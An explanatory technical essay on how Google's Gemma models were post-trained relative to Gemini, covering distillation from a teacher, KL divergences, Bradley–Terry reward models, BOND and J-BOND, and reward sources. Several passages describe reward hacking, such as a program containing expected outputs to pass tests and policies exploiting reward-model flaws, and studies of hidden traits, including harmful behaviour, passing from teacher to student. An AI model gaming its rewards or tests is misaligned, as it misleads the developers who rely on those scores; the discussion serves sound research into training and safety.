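Google's statements that Gemma is similar to Gemini on safety concern policies and tests. The Gemma Team aligned Gemma 3 with Google's safety policies "in line with Gemini models", and *Gemma 4 Technical Report* states that Gemma 4 undergoes the same safety evaluations as Gemini. Two teams can follow the same policy and pass the same tests with quite different training, for instance if one relies on demonstrations of refusals and the other on penalties during reinforcement learning. On the derivative reading, Gemma's safety training may have differed from Gemini's in this way.

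Outsiders can test whether Gemma and Gemini behave alike by giving both the same prompts, but they need Google's help to investigate the other questions. The results of such a test are hard to interpret. Similar answers could come from a shared recipe, distillation from one model to the other, or two separate attempts to satisfy the same policy. If the answers differ, the cause could be separate tuning or the difference in size.

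## Demonstration data and distillation from a larger teacher

Supervised fine-tuning gives a model its first examples of how an assistant should answer, so the source of those examples strongly influences the result. For Gemma 1, people and models both wrote the examples. For Gemma 2, a larger teacher model wrote most of the answers and also supplied target probabilities. If that teacher was a Gemini model, Gemma partly imitates Gemini, which would link the two families more closely than any shared method. None of the Gemma reports names the teacher, so the case that it was a Gemini model rests on what Google discloses about its data and on how distillation works.

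### Who wrote Gemma's example answers

Google gives no proportions for Gemma 1's mixture of human-written and synthetic examples, but it does describe how it chose the mixture. According to *Gemma*, the team built separate sets of prompts for skills such as instruction following, factuality, creativity and safety, and a larger model judged blind comparisons of the responses. The judge reasoned step by step and applied written criteria. The larger model therefore had some influence over Gemma 1 even where people had written the examples. For example, if the judge favored answers with many caveats, the team would have chosen a mixture that produced more of them.

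For Gemma 2, the team added internal and public data to the Gemma 1.1 collection. The only public source it names in *Gemma 2* is LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of about a million conversations between people and various developers' chatbots. The team used the prompts but not the chatbots' answers, so Gemma 2 probably learned to answer them as its teacher did. Google doesn't explain this choice, but AI companies often forbid using their models' output to train a competitor, and answers from many chatbots would also have taught Gemma a jumble of styles.

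The same organization, LMSYS, ran Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous chatbots' answers. Gemma 2 27B scored 1218 there, ahead of the much larger Llama 3 70B at 1206. Training on public prompts is legitimate, but Gemma 2 was trained on questions much like those Arena voters ask, so its rating may slightly overstate its quality.

The Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 reports don't give the source of the examples, only what the team filtered out. All four Gemma reports mention removing "mistaken self-identification", which covers answers where a model gives the wrong name for itself. That would include an answer in which Gemini introduces itself as Gemini, but also a passage from a public dataset in which ChatGPT names itself, so the filter doesn't prove that the teacher was Gemini. Asking Gemma what it learned from is nearly useless, because Google has tried to remove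 the most obvious traces.

### Gemini's demonstrations

*Gemini* describes demonstration data more fully than any Gemma report. The team first collected prompts that were written by vendors, licensed from third parties, or generated by models. It then used them to gather demonstrations and human feedback, and as prompts for reinforcement learning. Gemma 2's developers also reused their fine-tuning prompts in reinforcement learning.

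Human experts wrote some of Gemini's demonstrations, and models wrote others, which people sometimes revised or checked. The Gemma reports describe filters for synthetic answers but no human editing. The Gemini team also made data for particular skills. For instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit, it generated answers and edited them until they complied. For other languages, it set aside English demonstrations that don't translate well, such as a request for a poem in iambic pentameter, and translated the rest. At least three people rated each translation, and the team kept it if most found it accurate. Gemma 1 and 2 were English-only, so they didn't need these translations.

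The Gemini team describes its use of feedback as a "data flywheel". Feedback shows where a model does badly, the developers collect new examples for those weak spots, and the improved model attracts the next round of feedback. Google can't easily do this with Gemma because people run it on their own machines, so Google never sees most of the conversations, whereas it does train on chats with the Gemini apps. Gemma could still benefit indirectly, since distillation from a Gemini teacher would transfer some of what Google had learned from Gemini's users.

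Google discloses less about demonstrations for later Gemini models. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes its post-training data as similar to that for Gemini 1.5, with pairs of instructions and responses in several media, human preferences and examples of tool use. The team changed its quality control by using "the model itself" to help with supervised fine-tuning, reward modeling and reinforcement learning. The report gives no example, but a model could plausibly check each demonstration against its instruction and reject the ones that fall short.

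Both families have used model-based checking since their first generation. *Gemini* explains that, for some of the first Gemini models' safety demonstrations, a language model revised the answers and chose between candidates. Gemma 1's judge was a larger model that compared finished answers, whereas Gemini 2.5 helped to check the data for its own training. A model is bad at catching mistakes that it would make itself. For example, a model that wrongly treats two cleaning products as safe to mix will approve a demonstration with the same mistake. A larger judge is less likely to share a small model's errors, though it will have its own.

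### Attribution, hedging and refusals

All four Gemma reports state, in nearly the same words, that adding data to encourage "better in-context attribution, hedging, and refusals to minimize hallucinations" improved factuality without harming other results. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Attribution means keeping to a source that the user supplies, so that a summary of a leaflet contains only what is in the leaflet. Hedging means admitting that a question has no answer or that the model can't give one. The refusals here are meant to prevent made-up answers, and differ from refusals of harmful requests.

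The first two Gemma reports introduce the practice with the words "Following Gemini". *Gemini* describes a matching experiment that compared the finished developer version of Gemini Pro with a version that had received no training aimed at factuality.

| Measure | No factuality training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with factual errors | 6.7% | 3.8% |
| Faithfulness to the given source | 40.2% | 60.0% |
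| Correct hedging | 0% | 69.3% |

People checked the answers for factual errors and faithfulness to a source, and an automatic test scored the hedging. The 95% confidence intervals don't overlap for either of the first two measures (for factual errors, they are 5.8–7.8% and 3.1–4.8%), so chance is an unlikely explanation. The team describes the error rate as "halved", which slightly overstates the 43% fall.

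The hedging result is the most striking and the hardest to interpret. The team defines hedging as the right response to an unanswerable prompt, such as a question with a false premise. A model that hedged on everything would do well on such prompts but be useless in practice. The team doesn't report how often the finished model hedged on questions it could have answered. The comparison also covers all the factuality training together, which could have included preference data and reinforcement learning as well as demonstrations.

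The Gemma reports give no numbers on this, including the share of the data that went to these behaviors, and they don't name the factuality tests. "Following Gemini" could mean that the team copied Gemini's examples or wrote new ones after seeing that the idea had worked. The later reports omit the phrase, perhaps only because the practice was no longer new to Gemma.

### Learning from a teacher's probabilities

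When Google pre-trained the 2B and 9B models of the second Gemma generation, it minimized this quantity, which *Gemma 2* gives as the distillation loss:

$$\sum_x -P_T(x \mid x_c)\,\log P_S(x \mid x_c)$$

Here $x_c$ is the text so far, and $x$ ranges over every possible next token. $P_T$ is the teacher's probability for that token and $P_S$ is the student's. The loss penalizes the student for giving a token a low probability, and the penalty is larger when the teacher's probability for that token is high.

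Suppose that only three tokens can follow "the mixture gives off": "chlorine", "toxic" and "a". The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. With natural logarithms, the three terms of the loss are 0.485, 0.183 and 0.230, which add up to about 0.90. Even a student that matched the teacher exactly would have a loss of about 0.80, because the teacher spreads its probability over several tokens, so training can reduce the loss by at most about 0.10.

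The training step depends on the difference between the teacher's and student's probabilities. It raises the student's score for "chlorine" in proportion to 0.2, lowers the score for "toxic" by the same amount and leaves the score for "a" unchanged. Ordinary next-token training uses only the word that came next in the document. If that word was "chlorine", the step would raise its score in proportion to 0.5 and lower the scores for "toxic" and "a" in proportion to 0.4 and 0.1, even though both are reasonable continuations.

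Fine-tuning on answers the teacher wrote falls between the two. The student trains on one token at each position, but that token is sampled from the teacher's probabilities, so over many samples about 70% would have "chlorine" and 20% "toxic". On average, this moves the student in the same direction as training on the full probabilities, but with more noise.

### Letting the student write

Both methods have a weakness when the training text comes from the teacher or from documents. The student trains only on text that a competent writer would produce, but after release it has to continue text it generated itself. For example, a small model might begin its answer to a question about mixing bleach and vinegar with "Yes, you can". The teacher never starts that way, so the student has seen no examples of how to recover and may go on to give instructions for mixing them.

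On-policy distillation addresses this by training the student on text it generates itself. The student answers a prompt, and the teacher computes probabilities for the next token at every position in that answer, including the positions after a mistake. After "Yes, you can", the teacher might give a high probability to "not" or to a correction. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's, the student writes new answers, and the cycle repeats. As in reinforcement learning, the student learns from its own attempts, but it gets guidance on every token and not just a score for the whole answer.

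The Gemma 2 team used this method along with the teacher's written answers, citing Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), who set it out in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*. They tested it on summarization, translation and arithmetic, and found that it worked better than distillation on a fixed set of texts. Four of the paper's seven authors, Nino Vieillard, Piotr Stanczyk, Sabela Ramos and Olivier Bachem, are listed as core contributors in *Gemma 4 Technical Report*. The Gemma Team cites the same paper for Gemma 3's "improved version" of distillation, so Gemma 3 probably used some form of the method too.

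Agarwal and colleagues also allowed different measures of the gap between teacher and student. The usual ones are two forms of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability:

$$D(P_T \,\|\, P_S) = \sum_x P_T(x)\,\log \frac{P_T(x)}{P_S(x)}$$

With the probabilities from the earlier example, forward KL is 0.7 log(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.4), or 0.097. The third token adds nothing because both models give it 0.1. Forward KL is the part of the Gemma 2 loss that training can reduce, so minimizing that loss is the same as minimizing forward KL. Reverse KL swaps the two models and weights by the student's probabilities, which gives 0.5 log(0.5/0.7) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.2), or 0.109.

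The two numbers are close, and both reach zero when the student matches the teacher. The choice matters when the student is too small to do so. For example, on some topic a teacher might explain the danger in 49% of its answers, decline in another 49%, and give a muddled mixture in the last 2%. A student that can't learn both styles cleanly might explain 30% of the time, decline 30%, and give a muddle 40%. Or it might explain 96% of the time, decline 2%, and give a muddle 2%. Lower is better, so forward KL favors the first option (0.42 against 1.24), while reverse KL favors the second (0.58 against 0.90).

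Small models trained with forward KL may therefore blur a teacher's behaviors together, while those trained with reverse KL may keep one and lose the others. With reverse KL, for example, a student could copy its teacher's explanations faithfully but almost never decline a request, even if the teacher declined half the time. The Gemma reports don't specify which divergence Google used in post-training, so people outside the company can't predict which distortion to expect.

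### The published tests of distillation

Google has published several tests of distillation on Gemma, all in pre-training. The main test in *Gemma 2* compared two 2B models, each trained on 500 billion tokens, one from scratch and the other with a 7B teacher. The model trained from scratch averaged 60.3 on three benchmarks, and the distilled model averaged 67.7. The team also used the 7B teacher with smaller students and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts unfamiliar text better. Distillation reduced perplexity from 23 to 21 for a student with 200 million parameters, from 19 to 17 for one with 400 million, and from 17 to 15 for one with a billion. Within this range, larger students benefited about as much as smaller ones.

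The 2B comparison, in which distillation gained seven points, holds the amount of text constant but not the amount of computation. By a common rule of thumb, a model needs two operations per parameter to read a token and six to learn from it. The 7B teacher would then need about 14 billion operations per token and the 2B student about 12 billion, so distillation more than doubles the computation unless the developers can reuse stored probabilities. The extra computation may still be worthwhile, since users will run the small model many times.

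The team also points to the released 2B model, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens, compared with 3 trillion for its Gemma 1 predecessor. It still averaged higher across all the benchmarks, at 48.7 against 44.2. The architecture had also changed, so this comparison is weaker evidence for distillation than the experiment with matched models.

For Gemma 3, Google used distillation in pre-training at every size, but changed the loss to use only some of the teacher's probabilities. The vocabulary has about 262,000 tokens, so a full set of probabilities for each position would be enormous. The Gemma Team instead sampled 256 tokens per position, weighted by the teacher's probabilities, then set the probabilities of all other tokens to zero and rescaled the rest to add up to one. In the three-token example, a sample that kept only "chlorine" and "toxic" would change their probabilities from 0.7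 and 0.2 to 0.78 and 0.22, and "a" would get zero. This method keeps roughly a thousandth of the probabilities while preserving most of the information they contain.

The team also examined how large the teacher should be. Earlier studies had often found that a small student learns better from a smaller teacher. The team suspected that those studies had trained for too short a time, so that a weaker teacher's help in preventing overfitting outweighed its lower quality. When it trained a student with a small teacher and with a large one for various lengths of time, the small teacher was better in short runs and the large one in long runs. That would justify a very large teacher for Gemma 3's pre-training, which ran to trillions of tokens. Post-training is much shorter, and the result doesn't show which teacher is best there.

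None of these tests measures distillation in post-training. Google hasn't published a comparison between a Gemma trained on a teacher's answers and one trained on human answers, or a measurement of what the on-policy stage added. Gemma 3's chat and mathematics scores are far above Gemma 2's, but Google changed the pre-training, the teacher and the reinforcement learning at the same time.

### Whether Gemma is closer to Flash than to Pro

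Google also uses distillation within the Gemini family, but only for smaller models such as Nano. *Gemini 2.5* states that models of "Flash size and below" use distillation, as in the 1.5 series. When Google introduced 1.5 Flash in May 2024, it named 1.5 Pro as the teacher.

| Models | Distillation in pre-training | Distillation in post-training | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | None reported | Some model-written answers | Not named |
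| Gemma 2 | 2B and 9B only | Teacher's answers, then on-policy | "A larger model" in post-training |
| Gemma 3 | All sizes | Yes, an "improved version" | A large instruction-tuned model |
| Gemma 4 | "Similar" to Gemma 3 | "Similar" to Gemma 3 | Not named |
| Gemini 1.0 Nano | Yes, stage not specified | Not specified | Larger Gemini models |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Yes, stage not specified | Not specified | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
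| Gemini 2.5 Flash and smaller | Probably | Not specified | Not named |

The Gemini 2.5 report describes a shortcut much like Gemma 3's. To save storage, the team keeps a "k-sparse" version of the teacher's probabilities, with values for only *k* tokens at each position (the report doesn't give *k*). Developers can store a teacher's probabilities only for text that exists before training begins. In on-policy distillation, the student writes new text during training, and the teacher has to process it as it comes. The passage therefore describes distillation on fixed text, most likely in pre-training, and leaves open whether Flash also learned from a teacher in post-training.

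In pre-training, Gemma 3 resembles Flash more than Pro. Both are smaller models that learned from a teacher's probabilities, and both used a similar method to keep only some of those probabilities. The Gemini 2.5 report gives no sign that 2.5 Pro had a teacher. Gemma 2 27B is an exception among the Gemma models, because Google trained it from scratch without a teacher. Gemma 3 is also closer to Flash in factual knowledge. On SimpleQA, Gemma 3 27B scores 10.0, compared with 8.6 for 1.5 Flash and 24.9 for 1.5 Pro.

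Flash is thus the better model to compare with Gemma for learning about Gemini's alignment, though only for lack of a stronger candidate. Google describes the 2.5 family's post-training, which includes fine-tuning, reward models and reinforcement learning, without separating Flash from Pro. If Google trained Flash with rewards of its own and Gemma mainly by imitation, the two models could have acquired the same habits in quite different ways.

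### Who taught Gemma

Gemma 2 27B was probably the 9B model's teacher in pre-training, but it can't have been the teacher for all the models in post-training. The team describes one post-training recipe for all three sizes, with "a larger model" as the teacher, and no Gemma was larger than 27B. If the 27B model followed that recipe, its teacher came from outside the Gemma family, and Gemini was Google's only obvious source of larger assistants.

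The argument is stronger for Gemma 3 because the Gemma Team distilled the 27B model in pre-training as well, and because Gemma 3 shares a tokenizer with Gemini 2.0, which would make a large Gemini 2.0 model a convenient teacher. For Gemma 4 there is also direct evidence, since Google's EU form lists the Gemini 3 family as a source of synthetic training data.

A Gemini teacher is therefore likely for Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, but the evidence doesn't identify a model. Google could have trained a large model as a teacher and never released it. A student can also learn from a teacher of its own size, which would weaken the argument from size. Google's guide for Gemma 3 developers describes the teacher only as a larger instruction-tuned model, which is no more specific than the technical report.

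Even a name such as "Gemini 2.0 Pro" would not fully identify the teacher, because Google tuned at least the first generation of Gemini differently for its own apps and for developers, and it keeps training models between releases. A researcher would also want to know whether the teacher had already been through safety training. The Gemma 3 report partly answers this by calling the post-training teacher instruction-tuned. The student was therefore copying an assistant that already refused and hedged to some extent, rather than a model trained only to predict text.

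The report does not describe the pre-training teacher this way. If Google used an instruction-tuned model in pre-training too, Gemma 3's "pre-trained" version already has traces of an assistant's behavior. Researchers often compare Gemma before and after post-training, and they usually treat the earlier version as untouched by it. If the teacher was instruction-tuned, they would underestimate how much of Gemma's behavior comes from post-training, including the teacher's.

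### Whether a student inherits its teacher's alignment

If a Gemini model did teach Gemma, Gemma probably inherited Gemini's alignment in its visible behavior on familiar prompts, since distillation is largely meant to copy such behavior. For example, if the teacher explains the danger of chlorine gas and suggests another product, the student will learn to do the same. But even a perfect copy of the teacher would be only a starting point, because Google also filters out unsafe answers and later applies reinforcement learning with its own rewards.

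A small student that imitates a large teacher can learn to answer confidently when it should hedge. The teacher may have learned the year a minor bridge opened and state it with confidence. If the student hasn't learned that year, the example trains it to answer such questions with a confident year, and it may make one up for the next bridge. On-policy distillation doesn't obviously fix this. When the student writes a wrong year, the teacher's probabilities favor the right year over "I don't know", because the teacher has learned the answer. The student would need examples that fit its own knowledge, which may be one reason the Gemma developers kept adding data on hedging and refusals even with a strong teacher.

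Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) demonstrated in *Subliminal Learning* that traits can also pass through text that seems unrelated to them. They told a model to love owls and had it write only sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. Before fine-tuning, the copy named the owl as its favorite animal about 12% of the time. Afterward, it did so more than 60% of the time. The researchers repeated the experiment with a teacher made harmful by fine-tuning on insecure code. Some of its students gave harmful answers to ordinary questions, although they had been trained only on filtered numbers.

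If this happened between Gemini and Gemma, Google's filters for unsafe text would miss it. But the effect appeared when teacher and student came from the same base model and mostly vanished when they didn't, for instance between GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen2.5-7B. Cloud and colleagues' mathematical explanation is that when two models start from the same weights, a small training step on the teacher's output moves the student toward the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever the output is about. When the starting weights differ, training on the same output no longer moves the student toward the teacher.

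Gemma and a large Gemini model differ in size, so they can't have the same starting weights, and hidden transfer of this kind from Gemini to Gemma is unlikely. Distillation in pre-training makes this somewhat less certain, because Gemma 3 already resembles its teacher across all sorts of text before post-training begins. The experiments with unrelated models don't show whether that much resemblance would be enough for hidden transfer when the weights differ.

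Using a different base model doesn't fully prevent this either. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov and colleagues (2026) adapted the technique to ordinary prose and found that it could carry hidden preferences between different kinds of model. A teacher can express an attitude in prose in many ways that a filter won't recognize, such as through the examples it chooses or what it praises in passing. Fine-tuning data for an assistant consists mostly of such prose, so Gemma could acquire some of its teacher's attitudes without sharing its weights.

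A teacher and student are more likely to share a base model when both come from the same family. A developer who uses one fine-tuned copy of Gemma 3 27B to write training data for another meets this condition exactly. Google may also meet it when it uses Gemini to help prepare data for the same Gemini's post-training. An unwanted trait is more likely to carry over from one round to the next if the model writes or rewrites examples than if it only rejects bad ones. The trait could carry over even if people have read the data and found nothing wrong with it.

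## Reward models and reinforcement learning

After Gemma learns from a teacher model, Google trains it further with reinforcement learning. The outcome depends on what the developers reward and on the algorithm that turns rewards into weight updates. Google has published more about the algorithm for Gemma and more about the rewards for Gemini, so the two accounts overlap only partly.

### From comparisons to scores

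Reinforcement learning needs a number for each answer, but raters mostly supply choices between answers. For the first Gemma models, the team connected the two with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. It gives the probability that a rater prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ for a prompt $x$, when the reward model scores them $r(x, y_1)$ and $r(x, y_2)$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

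In the earlier example about bleach and vinegar, the helpful answer scored 2.1 and the refusal −0.4. The gap is 2.5, so the formula gives a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−2.5)), or 92%, that a rater will choose the helpful answer. Training makes the raters' actual choices more probable by minimizing a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability of the answer the rater chose. If the rater chose the helpful answer, the loss is 0.08 and the scores hardly move. If the rater chose the refusal, the loss is 2.58 and training pulls the two scores toward each other.

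The resulting scores reflect how many raters prefer an answer, not how much better it is. If nine raters in ten prefer an answer with a friendly opening line, the best-fitting score gap is the natural logarithm of 9, or about 2.2. If only six in ten prefer an answer that corrects a dangerous mistake, because the others miss the correction, the gap is about 0.4. Reinforcement learning on these scores would reward the friendly opening more than the correction.

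*Gemma* states that the team trained its reward function this way "similarly to Gemini". This is the most direct link between the two families' reward models in any Gemma report, but it is a loose one. Google's description of the reward-model step for Gemini 1.0 doesn't name the Bradley–Terry model. Raters for Gemini 1.0 compared candidate responses but also gave feedback on individual ones, which the formula can't use. Bradley–Terry is also the standard choice across the industry, so two teams could easily have adopted it independently.

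### Making the scores harder to exploit

For the first Gemma, Google had a separate large model judge the policy's answers, both to limit reward hacking and to choose training settings. This helps because the policy doesn't train on the judge's verdicts. Each training step pushes the policy toward whatever the reward model scores highly, including answers it overrates. People use the judge only to choose between versions of the model, and a few such choices exploit its mistakes much more slowly than training would. But the check will miss any flaw that the judge and the reward model share, such as overrating long answers.

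For the second generation, Google replaced the reward model with one that *Gemma 2* describes as "an order of magnitude larger than the policy". A larger reward model can detect errors that a smaller one would miss, and users don't have to run it because it is needed only during training.

Gemma 2's reward model would have about 90 billion parameters if it is ten times the size of the 9B model, or about 270 billion if it is ten times the size of the 27B model. Google has never released a Gemma that large. Developers usually make a reward model by training an existing language model on comparisons, so this one probably began as a larger internal model, and Gemini is the obvious candidate. That would connect the two families, but it wouldn't mean that they shared a reward model, since two reward models that start from the same weights will score answers differently after training on different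 comparisons.

The new reward model also put more weight on conversation, especially over several turns. Suppose a user mentions that her bathroom has no window, and three messages later asks for a strong cleaner. Recommending a product with harsh fumes might look fine if only the last message is considered, but a reward model trained on longer conversations is more likely to give that answer a low score.

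### Best-of-N sampling

The "novel" algorithm in *Gemma* may be J-BOND. Sessa and colleagues used J-BOND for Gemma 1.1 but don't mention Gemma 1.0, so Google may have trained the Gemma 1.0 models, released in February 2024, differently. J-BOND is based on best-of-N distillation (BOND), which builds on best-of-N sampling, a simple way to get better answers from a model without training it.

In best-of-N sampling, the model generates N responses to a prompt and the reward model selects the one with the highest score. This works well, but generating the responses takes N times as much compute. BOND trains a policy to produce responses like the highest-scoring ones while generating only one per prompt.

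To do that, the developers need to know how often each response would win. Let $p_{\le}(y)$ be the probability that a random response from the original model scores no higher than $y$, and $p_{<}(y)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two different responses tie, the probability that best-of-N sampling returns $y$ is:

$$\pi_{\text{BoN}}(y) = p_{\le}(y)^N - p_{<}(y)^N$$

The first term is the probability that none of the N responses beats $y$. The second subtracts the probability that all of them are worse than $y$, because then $y$ is not among them. Sessa and colleagues write the same quantity as the original probability of $y$ multiplied by a penalty for low rank and a correction for repeated samples.

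Suppose a model has three possible responses to the shower question, which the reward model ranks from worst to best in the order below. With N = 4, their probabilities change as follows.

| Response | Original probability | $p_{\le}$ | Best-of-4 probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines to discuss chemicals | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5⁴ = 0.0625 |
| Warns about the gas | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8⁴ − 0.5⁴ = 0.3471 |
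| Warns and suggests a single product | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1 − 0.8⁴ = 0.5904 |

Only the ranking matters here, which distinguishes BOND from the usual form of RLHF. The usual objective is to maximize the average reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \lambda\, D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

$D$ is the KL divergence, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this objective multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{r(y)/\lambda}$, then rescales the results so they add up to one. With scores of 0, 1 and 2 and a $\lambda$ of 1, the three responses would have probabilities of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53, which is close to best-of-4. If a flaw in the reward model raised the top score from 2 to 10, the usual method would give that response 99.97% of the probability, while best-of-4 would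 still give it 59%.

Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this makes BOND more resistant to reward hacking, though they don't test it directly. The protection can only be partial, because if the flaw caused the refusal to be ranked first, best-of-4 would raise the refusal's probability from 50% to 94%.

The BOND paper also proves that best-of-N sampling is the solution to an RLHF problem, with $\lambda$ equal to 1/(N − 1). The reward in that problem is the logarithm of $p_{\le}(y)$, plus a small correction. BOND therefore does more to discourage bad answers than to improve good ones. In the example, the logarithms are −0.69, −0.22 and 0, so moving from the worst response to the middle one gains 0.47, while moving from the middle one to the best gains only 0.22.

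### How BOND trains the policy

BOND measures the gap between the policy $\pi$ and the best-of-N distribution with the Jeffreys divergence, a weighted average of forward and reverse KL:

$$J_\beta = (1-\beta)\, D(\pi_{\text{BoN}} \,\|\, \pi) + \beta\, D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{BoN}})$$

Sessa and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.5 for Gemma, which weights forward and reverse KL equally. Forward KL alone can blur different styles of answer together, and reverse KL alone can make the model drop all but one style. In the three-response example, the original model's divergence from best-of-4 is 0.67, and training would bring it toward zero.

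Minimizing forward KL amounts to supervised fine-tuning on winning responses, while minimizing reverse KL is reinforcement learning on the policy's own responses, with a reward based on rank. Sessa and colleagues tested a combination of the two on a news summarization task, mostly with N = 8. Weighting them equally reduced both divergences and produced summaries that ranked about as high as those from reverse KL alone and clearly higher than those from forward KL alone.

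A large N takes a lot of compute, so BOND also has an iterative version, which trains the policy toward the best of two responses, makes the result the new starting point and repeats. This works because choosing the best of two responses, when each is already the best of two, is the same as choosing the best of four. In the example, best-of-2 sampling changes the probabilities to 0.25, 0.39 and 0.36, and applying it again gives 0.0625, 0.3471 and 0.5904, the same as best-of-4 sampling. On the summarization task, the reward kept rising with iterative BOND, whereas it leveled off when N was fixed at 4, 8 or 16.

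Five rounds of best-of-2 amount to best-of-32, which would give the top response in the example 99.9% of the probability. If the reward model had ranked a wrong response first, the policy would almost always give that response. The number of rounds affects both how varied Gemma's answers are and how much the reward model's mistakes matter, but none of the Gemma reports gives this number.

J-BOND is the version that Google used in practice. For each prompt, the policy writes one response, and a slowly changing copy of the policy, called the anchor, writes two. Training makes the policy more likely to produce the better of the anchor's two responses. The policy's own response gets a reward of −log 16 (about −2.77) if it scores below both anchor responses and zero otherwise. For a response of median quality, both anchor responses will be better about a quarter of the time, so its average reward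 is −0.69, or log 0.5, as the theory requires. The anchor's weights then move a small part of the way toward the policy's, 2% per step in the main Gemma experiments.

### The Gemma experiments

Sessa and colleagues tested J-BOND on Gemma 2B and 7B, using conversational prompts and a large reward model. On the 7B model, they compared it with REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, run with four penalties for drift from the starting model: 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. Larger penalties gave REINFORCE lower rewards. J-BOND didn't need a fixed penalty, and it achieved a better trade-off between reward and drift than any of the four REINFORCE runs.

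On the 7B model, moving the anchor by 2% at every step gave the same rewards as replacing it every 50 steps, but with much less drift. On the 2B model, the reward rose faster as the anchor speed increased from 1% to 5% to 10%. An extra penalty for moving away from the anchor slowed the drift and improved the trade-off between reward and drift.

These results are good evidence that J-BOND raises a reward model's score efficiently, but weaker evidence that it produces better answers, because the scores on the graphs come from the same reward model used to train the policy. Low drift is somewhat reassuring, since a policy that stays close to its starting point has less room to exploit mistakes in the scores.

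Human raters provided a more independent check by comparing Gemma 1.1 with Mistral 7B v0.2 Instruct, an open model from the French company Mistral. They used about 1,000 prompts for following instructions and about 400 for basic safety. With ties split evenly, Gemma 1.1 had these win rates.

| Model | Following instructions | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 61.2% | 63.5% |
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 45.0% | 60.1% |

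The 2B model lost to a much larger model on instruction following but beat it on safety. These results show that the training recipe as a whole was competitive for its time. They don't separate the effect of J-BOND from that of the data or the reward model, because raters didn't compare Gemma 1.1 with a version trained by REINFORCE.

### Gemma 3's three kinds of reward

For Gemma 3, the Gemma Team used an improved version of BOND and combined rewards from running code, checking mathematical answers, and averaged reward models based on human preferences. The team gives these as examples of "a variety of reward functions", so it may have used others.

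A policy can also exploit the rewards for code and mathematics, even though they don't depend on raters' tastes. A mathematical solution with two errors that cancel out gets full reward, and a program that contains the expected outputs can pass the tests without solving the problem.

BOND makes it easier to combine such rewards because it uses only ranks. A reward model's scores have no natural scale, while a mathematical answer might score 0 or 1. Ranking the responses to each prompt avoids deciding how many reward-model points should equal one correct answer.

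However, binary rewards would also make the published version of J-BOND learn slowly from hard problems. Suppose the anchor solves a problem 5% of the time. J-BOND penalizes a wrong answer only when both of the anchor's responses are right, which happens once in 400 attempts. Both are wrong about 90% of the time, and the algorithm then trains the policy on one of them. Google may have addressed this in its undisclosed improvements to BOND, for example by drawing more samples.

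Gemma 3's results are consistent with the new rewards having a strong effect. From Gemma 2 27B to Gemma 3 27B, the score on MATH rose from 55.6 to 89.0 and the score on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, rose from 20.4 to 29.7. The score on SimpleQA, which tests factual recall, barely changed, from 9.2 to 10.0. Reinforcement learning can help a model make better use of what it already knows, but it adds few facts. However, training on a strong teacher's outputs could produce much the same pattern, because a small model can imitate methods more easily than it can memorize facts.

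### Rewards for Gemini

For Gemini 1.0, Google trained reward models on raters' feedback about creativity, safety, factuality and other qualities. The team found that how useful the feedback was depended greatly on which prompts they chose and how they sampled the candidate responses. If all the candidates are good, for example, the reward model learns little about bad answers from the raters' choices.

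The team then alternated between improving the policy and improving the reward model. As the policy changes, it starts to write answers unlike those raters have compared, and the reward model's scores become less reliable. Collecting feedback on the new answers corrects this and is another defense against reward hacking, but the Gemma reports don't mention using it. Google doesn't name the algorithm for Gemini 1.0 or give the size of its reward models.

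Gemini 1.5 also learned from human preferences. *Gemini 2.5* treats that model mainly as a baseline and reports that, since announcing Gemini 1.5, Google has increased the computation for reinforcement learning and changed the algorithm to keep longer training runs stable. Google also added more complex environments, meaning tasks in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again, sometimes with tools. The report gives no amounts and doesn't describe the algorithm.

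Two kinds of reward received particular attention: verifiable rewards, which Google also used for Gemma 3, and "model-based generative rewards". The report doesn't define the latter, but the term usually refers to a language model that writes out an assessment of an answer before grading it, whereas an ordinary reward model produces only a number. Developers can also give a generative reward model a new task by changing its instructions.

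Google credits these changes, along with better data, for part of Gemini 2.5's progress. On LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), 2.5 Pro scored 122 points higher than 1.5 Pro, and 2.5 Flash scored 111 points higher than 1.5 Flash. But the architecture and pre-training also improved, and Google doesn't report how much reinforcement learning contributed.

### The reward model and the critic

The safety chapter of *Gemini 2.5* gives the clearest account of rewards for any Gemini model. The reward during reinforcement learning combines the output of a "Data Reward Model" with a critic's grades against written criteria.

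To train the Data Reward Model, the team collects prompts from conversations between people and models, or between two models, and generates a representative range of responses. Raters then give feedback on them, often by comparing several at once. The reward model learns to reproduce the raters' judgements, so it can score many more responses during reinforcement learning than people could.

The critic needs no new human data. Its criteria for the shower question might include whether the answer mentions the toxic gas, whether it offers a safe alternative and whether it lectures the user. If answers become too preachy, developers can rewrite the criterion about lecturing and test the new wording on saved answers before using it in training. To correct the reward model in the same way, they would have to collect new comparisons.

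Each source of reward can make up for some of the other's weaknesses. Raters may miss a technical error that a written criterion covers, but they may notice that an answer is unpleasant even though it meets every criterion. An answer that exploits one source may still score badly on the other. How well this works depends on how the two are weighted, and Google doesn't publish the weights or the criteria.

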